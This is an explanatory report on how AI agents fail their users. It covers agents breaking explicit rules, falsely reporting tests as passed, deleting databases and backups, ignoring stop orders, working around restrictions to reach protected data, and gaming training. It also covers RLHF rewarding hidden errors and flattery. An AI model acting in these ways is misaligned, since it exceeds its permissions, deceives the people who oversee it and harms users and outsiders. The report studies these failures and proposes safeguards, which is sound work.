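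Among episodes with a known cause, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction in about half, and the instruction was incomplete or ambiguous in about a fifth. Most of the rest also look like execution errors, although a fuller instruction might have prevented some of them. Even if every undetermined case came from an underspecified instruction, such instructions would have contributed to only 42% of all episodes.

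The cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. Two human experts gave an episode exactly the same causes only 65% of the time, and the language model matched their agreed answer 72% of the time. "Failed to follow a clear instruction" was also used for cases that fitted none of the more specific causes. The general pattern is probably right, but the exact shares are uncertain.

This pattern comes from complaints, though, and broken rules are easy to complain about. A developer who wrote "don't touch the database" can point to that line when an agent ignores it. When an agent fills a gap in the instructions with a reasonable guess, the developer has no such line and may accept the result without thinking about it. Specification errors may therefore make up a larger share of the failures that developers miss, as they seem to in ordinary chat.

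Rewording an instruction can fix the problem when the agent has misunderstood it. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with navigation, and got a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. Rewording is much less likely to help someone who has already told an agent three times not to mark tasks as done. Repeating a rule may still be worthwhile late in a long session, in case the agent has lost the earlier context, but if the agent breaks the rule again soon afterwards, the wording probably isn't the problem.

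### Does the same failure come back?

If one session contained a failure, the chance that the next session in the same project also contained one was 0.52, compared with 0.34 after a session without one. It would be natural to conclude that corrections don't last, but the same numbers could arise if no session had any effect on the next. Suppose half of all projects are difficult, with a failure in 62% of sessions, and half are easy, with a failure in 20%. The chance of a failure following a failure would be:

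(0.62² + 0.20²) / (0.62 + 0.20) = 0.52

After a session without a failure, it would be:

(0.38 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.38 + 0.80) = 0.34

A session with a failure is more likely to come from a difficult project, and so is the session after it. Real projects must differ in difficulty to some extent. Some developers also complain more than others, which would have the same effect.

Particular kinds of failure also tended to recur. A session with failures was about four times as likely as usual to include a badly formed command if the previous session had included one. The researchers think such problems return until someone fixes their cause. For example, an agent that keeps using the wrong path for a folder may need the correct path in its standing instructions.

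Only 9% of episodes in the log had a visible resolution, mainly because satisfied developers tend to move on without saying so. Among the episodes that did, the agent fixed the fault after the developer pushed back in 91%, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. But the study included only failures that a developer had complained about, so it would have missed cases where an agent fixed its own mistake before anyone objected. The 91% figure therefore overstates how much agents depend on being corrected.

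Complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share were about broken constraints and false reports. Better models probably explain much of the fall. Some of it could also come from developers checking less, which would look the same in the log.

### Pushback and security flaws

The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions and classifies individual prompts. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts.

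The 50.2% figure is surprisingly high compared with *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which found about one failure for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions. Some of those sessions came from an earlier release of the same dataset. One failure can provoke several complaints, and that study was stricter, discarding many doubtful cases. The figure is a better measure of how much developers steer agents than of how often agents fail.

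Developers pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent wrote. The agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions and none of it in 25%, and developers pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in every group. The rate of new security flaws varied more. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit. Commits written almost wholly by agents introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate for commits written by people alone (0.12). The rate was 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together.

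Hidden failures are a plausible explanation. Developers can see when a page looks wrong or a button does nothing. An injection flaw, one of the types Semgrep found, lets an attacker slip commands into an ordinary input field, but the program works normally until someone tries. Developers who delegated nearly everything put more prompting effort into each committed line than the others did, so they were still involved. They may have checked what the program did but missed flaws in code they hadn't read or didn't know how to judge.

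The data can't settle this, because developers chose how to work. Those who let an agent write everything may be less experienced, or may build more web applications, which can be attacked in more ways. The log also doesn't record what developers noticed, and someone might knowingly leave a flaw in a prototype that nobody else will use.

The line counts are another reason for caution. The flaw rate for all commits was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely higher than the rate for people alone. If that figure pools all the lines, commits written almost wholly by agents can account for at most about 6% of them, although they come from 41% of sessions. Some commits credited to people would then have to be enormous, and they may include copied or automatically generated files, which could have few flaws per line and make human code look safer than it is.

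An experiment could answer the question better. Researchers would give developers the same task and randomly assign them either to write the code with an agent or to delegate all of it. They would plant the same flaws in the code for both groups, then ask each person what they had noticed.

### What delegation changes

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems, including chatbots, voice assistants and coding agents. In 453 cases a person took part at every step, and in the other 242 the system took the lead. The paper identifies 12 kinds of breakdown, all of which occurred in both groups, but people could see, stop and undo less when the system was leading. Because the cases come from databases of publicized incidents, they show which failures can happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

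When people delegate, each check has to cover more actions. SWE-chat sessions average about nine agent actions per prompt. If each action had a 1% chance of being wrong (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistake between prompts would be about 9%. With 100 actions, it would be 63%. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. Harm can happen much faster than that. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds during a routine task.

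People who can't follow every action tend to rely on the agent's summary, but reading it more carefully won't reveal that it wrongly reports the tests as passed. In 28% of the false reports in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, and it typically reported the developer's condition as met when it wasn't. Anyone who opens a web page can see that a claim about it is false, but false claims about security or backups may go unnoticed until there is an attack or a disk fails.

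An agent's mistakes can also affect people outside the project. Of the damage done by command-line agents, 8% was to something external, compared with 2% for agents in editors. One agent in Wang and colleagues' collection removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system, and it couldn't restore the person's place. The stranger couldn't push back because they had no connection to the conversation.

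Users may discover an agent's mistake too late for a new instruction to help. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a computer desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Even when users notice early, the agent may not stop when told to. Summer Yue repeatedly told her agent to stop deleting email, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut the process down.

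### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported several cases in which its model Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and in others it worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

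Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of the company's cases in more detail. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later.

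Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That sounds like an execution error, at least where the restriction was part of the instructions. The false tip is harder to classify, because sending a tip is an obvious example task on a page that collects them. If the instructions didn't rule out submitting real forms, the fault was at least partly in the specification.

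A line such as "never send tips to the police" would have covered that case but no other sensitive form. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic made broader changes. The company says it is modifying Claude's training, and it has cut live web access for internal evaluations. An agent without web access can't submit the wrong form, however badly someone words its task. But the web restriction doesn't cover Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude, where some of the other incidents happened.

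Past incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic found three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff identified transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

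Finding the four known cases again was a useful check on the method, but all four came from evaluations built by the same partner. In each, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had given it access. A search that finds these cases might still miss a different kind of incident. To discover that the instructions were false, someone would have had to check the network connection, not just reread them.

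### Written rules and enforced ones

A developer whose agent keeps making the same mistake can add a line to a rule file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files seem to help, but not enough to rely on. Cai and colleagues found that compliance with a rule improved after developers changed it but was still far from complete. Some of that gain might have happened anyway, since people tend to edit a rule when an agent has followed it unusually badly. Neither of the large session studies recorded whether developers wrote a rule after each failure, so they can't show whether rule files prevent repeated mistakes.

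Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, came closer to a test. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents, while a language model played the developer. It worked from a list of what the real developer had wanted, which standards they had applied, and what had led them to make each request, so it could respond to actions that weren't in the recording. One agent had instructions to avoid the actions that the real developer had objected to, and another had instructions to repeat them. The researchers scored each replay like this:

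score = share of goals met × (real follow-ups + 1) / (simulated follow-ups + 1)

Suppose the real developer sent five messages after the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals after two simulated follow-ups scores 0.8 × 6/3, or 1.6. If it needs eight follow-ups, it scores 0.8 × 6/9, or 0.53.

The agent that avoided the rejected actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. This is weak evidence for rule files, because the other agent was told to repeat known mistakes and there was no ordinary agent for comparison. The corrections also came from the same sessions the agents were replaying, whereas a rule file has to help with new work. The experiment was designed to test the simulated developer, on the assumption that avoiding rejected actions saves trouble. With three other simulators, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

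The replays may be more useful for choosing an agent. When 16 developers saw their own past sessions replayed with three different agents, 14 of them changed how they ranked the agents. If an agent keeps ignoring a clear rule, switching agents may work better than writing the rule again.

People can also have software enforce the rule. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt reaches the agent through the same channel as every other instruction, so the agent can weigh it against them. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The agent that destroyed a database in nine seconds used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. If the token had covered only domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database, regardless of its instructions.

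Software can also check an agent's work as it goes. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, among failures with a visible resolution, agents fixed about a fifth of badly formed commands by themselves, compared with 3% of failures overall. The researchers suggest the rate is higher for these commands because the computer often reports such errors immediately. A program that rejects any change to a protected folder would give the agent the same kind of feedback. Such checks work only for rules that a program can test, such as "don't edit this folder", and not for rules like "keep the design simple".

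Organisations also have to work out which instruction produced a bad result. *Building an internal agent* describes a company that makes this much easier by putting a link to the relevant prompt in every message its automated workflows send. Almost anyone at the company can edit most of these prompts. The company mostly improves its agents by responding to complaints and skimming the day's activity. Its dashboard counts errors, but the company doesn't yet assess whether each run did what it was supposed to, so a run that finishes without an error but produces the wrong result could easily go unnoticed.

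### Asking first

An agent can resolve some specification errors by asking a question before it starts. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 44% of episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent involved an underspecified instruction. For pagination, the agent could have asked whether the developer wanted separate pages or continuous scrolling.

Agents don't often stop to ask for clarification. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code did so in about 3% of turns. Anthropic's own study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found much more frequent stops. The developers in *SWE-chat* all work on public projects and chose to record their sessions, so the 3% may not apply to other Claude Code users.

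Asking more questions would also cause problems. Some developers in the session logs complained that an agent kept asking for confirmation after they had told it to stop. People may also check the result less carefully after answering questions, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. And an agent has to recognise a gap in the instructions before it can ask about it, so the failures it causes by confidently assuming the wrong thing will mostly remain.

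The more harm a wrong guess would do, the more useful it is for an agent to ask first. Wang and colleagues report that a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 without checking. Asking before it paid would have interrupted the journalist only briefly.

### Approving what can't be undone

Few of the failures that developers reported did lasting harm. In 90.5% of the episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the failure led to extra effort or lost trust, and another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. The severity labels are rough, since they matched the experts' labels in 64% of cases. The low rate of lasting harm depends on people watching, because developers often caught a fault before it spread.

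In most of those 11 episodes, an agent did something it had no authority to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that nobody had saved to it. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project. Someone who wants to supervise an agent without watching everything could start by requiring approval for actions such as publishing, paying, deleting and contacting other people. Requiring approval for every action would mean about nine decisions per prompt at SWE-chat's average, and people would probably soon approve them without reading.

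A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration, and no checkpoint came before the export. Even a well-chosen approval step can fail if the agent can bypass it. At Amazon, changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but a coding agent called Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and could make them without it. While fixing a bug, Kiro deleted and recreated part of the system, taking a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An agent should therefore have its own, narrower permissions, so that approval doesn't depend on whose account it is using.

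Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that nobody catches in time. Wang and colleagues note that an undo button works only if the action preserves whatever is needed to reverse it. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it erased a whole drive partition. It used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the files failed. Backups help in such cases only if the agent can't delete them too.

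The woman with the inbox had this protection without planning it, because she had asked her assistant to archive messages rather than delete them. A week later the electricity bill was overdue, but it was still in the archive.

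## When corrections become training data

When the woman with the inbox adds "never archive bills", she changes only how the assistant handles her own mail. If she also clicks thumbs-down or types an angry message, the company behind the assistant may use that reaction to train its next model, which then affects everyone's mail. Her new instruction is about bills, but training on reactions favours any behaviour that draws fewer complaints, so it reduces failures only to the extent that people notice them.

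Suppose a company is choosing between two models, and people complain about every failure they notice. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people notice | 10% of tasks | 4% of tasks |
| Failures that people miss | 0% | 8% |
| All failures | 10% | 12% |

Going by complaints, the company would choose B, which fails more often. Training on reactions makes a great many small choices of this kind.

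Missed failures don't always cause this mistake. If people noticed half of each model's failures, A would draw complaints in 5% of tasks and B in 6%, and the company would choose correctly. The complaint rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that people notice, so the ranking goes wrong only when that share differs enough between the models. So the many invisible failures in chat logs don't prove that training on those logs makes models worse. The danger is that training can reduce complaints by making failures harder to notice, which may be easier than preventing them.

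### What a partial view rewards

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces a hand-written reward function. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out which behavior this training rewards when people see only part of what an agent did.

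Let *s* be everything that happened, *G*(*s*) its true value, and *o* the part the person sees. The person considers each sequence of events *s′* that could lie behind *o* and gives it a probability *B*(*s′* | *o*). The value they see is then an average over those possibilities:

*G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *o*) × *G*(*s′*)

With enough comparisons, RLHF trains the agent to maximise *G*ₒᵦₛ instead of *G*.

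In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. If the log is empty, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −8. (These values are invented too.) If half of all attempts succeed:

1. Leaving errors visible is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average.

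2. Hiding them is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, so it is the worse policy.

3. A person who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure values it at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2.

4. To that person, hiding errors seems to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so training favours it.

Visible errors would score better only if the person put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%. Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The trained agent looks better to the person than the best possible agent does, and the person overestimates the trained agent by more.

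Too much suspicion leads to a different fault, overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to correct the person's underestimate of its work. Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 10 and a success with a long, tedious log is worth 8. If the person sees an empty log and thinks there is a 70% chance the agent succeeded and a 30% chance it did nothing, they value the result at only 7. The agent then gets a higher rating by printing the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

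The paper proves that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the person, the learned policy must have at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the person's choices follow a fixed formula. It doesn't estimate how often either fault occurs in practice.

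RLHF can work better when it accounts for the person's limited view. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given what the person could see and what they believed found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with more than one goal. A company would also rarely know what each user believes about an empty log.

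### A disputed experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on people, using small models that are now very old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

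The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
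|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. These programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student thought of. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the one written before RLHF passed 58% but failed the student's first test.

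When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* disputes the story results. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They repeated the general-preference version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of accuracy.

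They blame the missing text for the original result, but their follow-up makes that less certain. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance and the drop in accuracy didn't return, so something about the older setup must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task. About a third of the programming prompts had also lost text, though they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

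*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long text is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors with no time to check long documents. Such supervisors are reasonable to study, but the evaluators in their experiment did have the story. Imitating such supervisors also doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should be missing most of the story.

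The story experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-run RLHF. It is better evidence about what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one, because the model can then score higher only by sounding convincing. The programming result is more reliable, but nobody has repeated it with the cuts removed.

Other experiments support the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but in a shopping task it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true statements chosen to mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated users' feedback can produce harmful behaviour.

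### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that this one and others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It is uncertain how much of the problem came from the clicks, because this was an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

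Before release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. Those results came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had added to training. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained to attract those clicks will also do well in a trial that counts them.

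The release began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. User reactions, which had probably contributed to the problem, also helped expose it. The flattery was obvious enough for people to object within days, and a subtler change might have lasted much longer.

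OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

Approval can also mislead in less obvious cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might undermine a person's judgement or control over their decisions. These had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. People may value such conversations for good reasons, but training on the ratings would encourage more of them.

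Models can also learn to avoid being scored. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* explains how the company trains its coding agent on users' reactions. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those failures. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the agent also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

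Cursor argues that real users are less forgiving than an artificial test, so each trick the agent tries becomes a bug report. Users can only report the tricks they notice, though. Cursor's training seems to have helped, since dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and users kept slightly more of the agent's edits, but both figures could also improve if the agent's mistakes became harder to see.

Giving a reaction more weight in training can make this worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained chatbots to attract "Love" reactions and tested each version on at least a million real prompts. Versions trained with more weight on the reactions received more of them, but the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

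### Learning from what people write

A written correction contains much more information than a click. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use it without asking anyone to rate answers. Their method gives the model the original request again, along with the user's next message, and checks how this changes the probability of each piece of the answer:

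change = log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

Training then makes pieces with a positive change more likely and those with a negative change less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. If the probability of the word "water" fell from 0.6 to 0.06 once the model could see the objection (invented figures), the change would be log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training therefore discourages the extra words, not the whole answer.

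The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a set chosen for containing feedback. The main results for one of them, Qwen3-8B, were:

| Test | Before | After training on chosen conversations | After training on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality, judged by another model | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
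| Difficult mathematics and programming | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Academic knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they mostly disappear with random conversations. A smaller model improved by 8.2 points on general quality but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and programming. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting follow-up messages. Still, training on users' real corrections improved a model on tests that don't depend on what those users had noticed.

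This training also avoids part of the problem with models A and B. If a person leaves without replying, there is no next message to learn from, so their silence doesn't count as approval. A person who misses a mistake and changes the subject usually has almost no effect either, although the researchers occasionally saw a slight push towards the original answer. Someone who believes a wrong answer and praises it could still reinforce the mistake. The researchers argue that the method serves users' real interests, but this assumes that people's replies reflect how good the answer was, which they don't when the failure is hidden.

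They also found that a model could adapt quickly to one person's taste, but other AI models played the users, and the preferences were about style, such as short answers or no emojis. Those preferences are easy to check, so the result offers little evidence about mistakes that are hard to spot.

Corrections can also be wrong or unhelpful. *WildReward* (2026) found users complaining when a model had rightly refused a sensitive request, so its researchers had to filter the feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared two answers from a stronger model, one written with the user's feedback and the other a fresh answer to the original request. The answer written with feedback won only 44% of comparisons, even when the judge could see the feedback, so a better model sometimes helps more than a correction to a worse one.

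### Asking later, and checking the quiet cases

A company can also wait to ask for feedback until people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings a language model gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings it gave after a simulated purchase and its outcome. Then 200 people tried to buy products that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant.

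| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions people regretted | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, although one often led them to buy the wrong thing. In one test example, that version falsely said that two televisions met the 8K requirement.

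Liang and colleagues let participants learn immediately whether the product was suitable, which made later feedback unusually easy to collect. The woman with the inbox would probably have given her assistant a thumbs-up on the day it tidied her mail and a thumbs-down a week later, when she found the overdue bill. But many outcomes take years to appear, and people may not connect them with the AI's mistake.

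When the outcome is slow to appear, a company can have reviewers check a random sample of tasks that drew no complaint. For model B, about 1 in 12 of these tasks would contain a failure. If the reviewers recognised every failure, checking 50 tasks would give them about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

They might still choose the wrong model. The students in the programming experiment recognised only about 52% of the wrong programs that the model wrote after RLHF. If reviewers recognised the same share of model B's hidden failures, its measured failure rate would rise from 4% to about 8%, which would still look better than model A's 10%. They would have to recognise more than three-quarters of B's hidden failures for A to look better, so they would probably need more time or information than B's users had.
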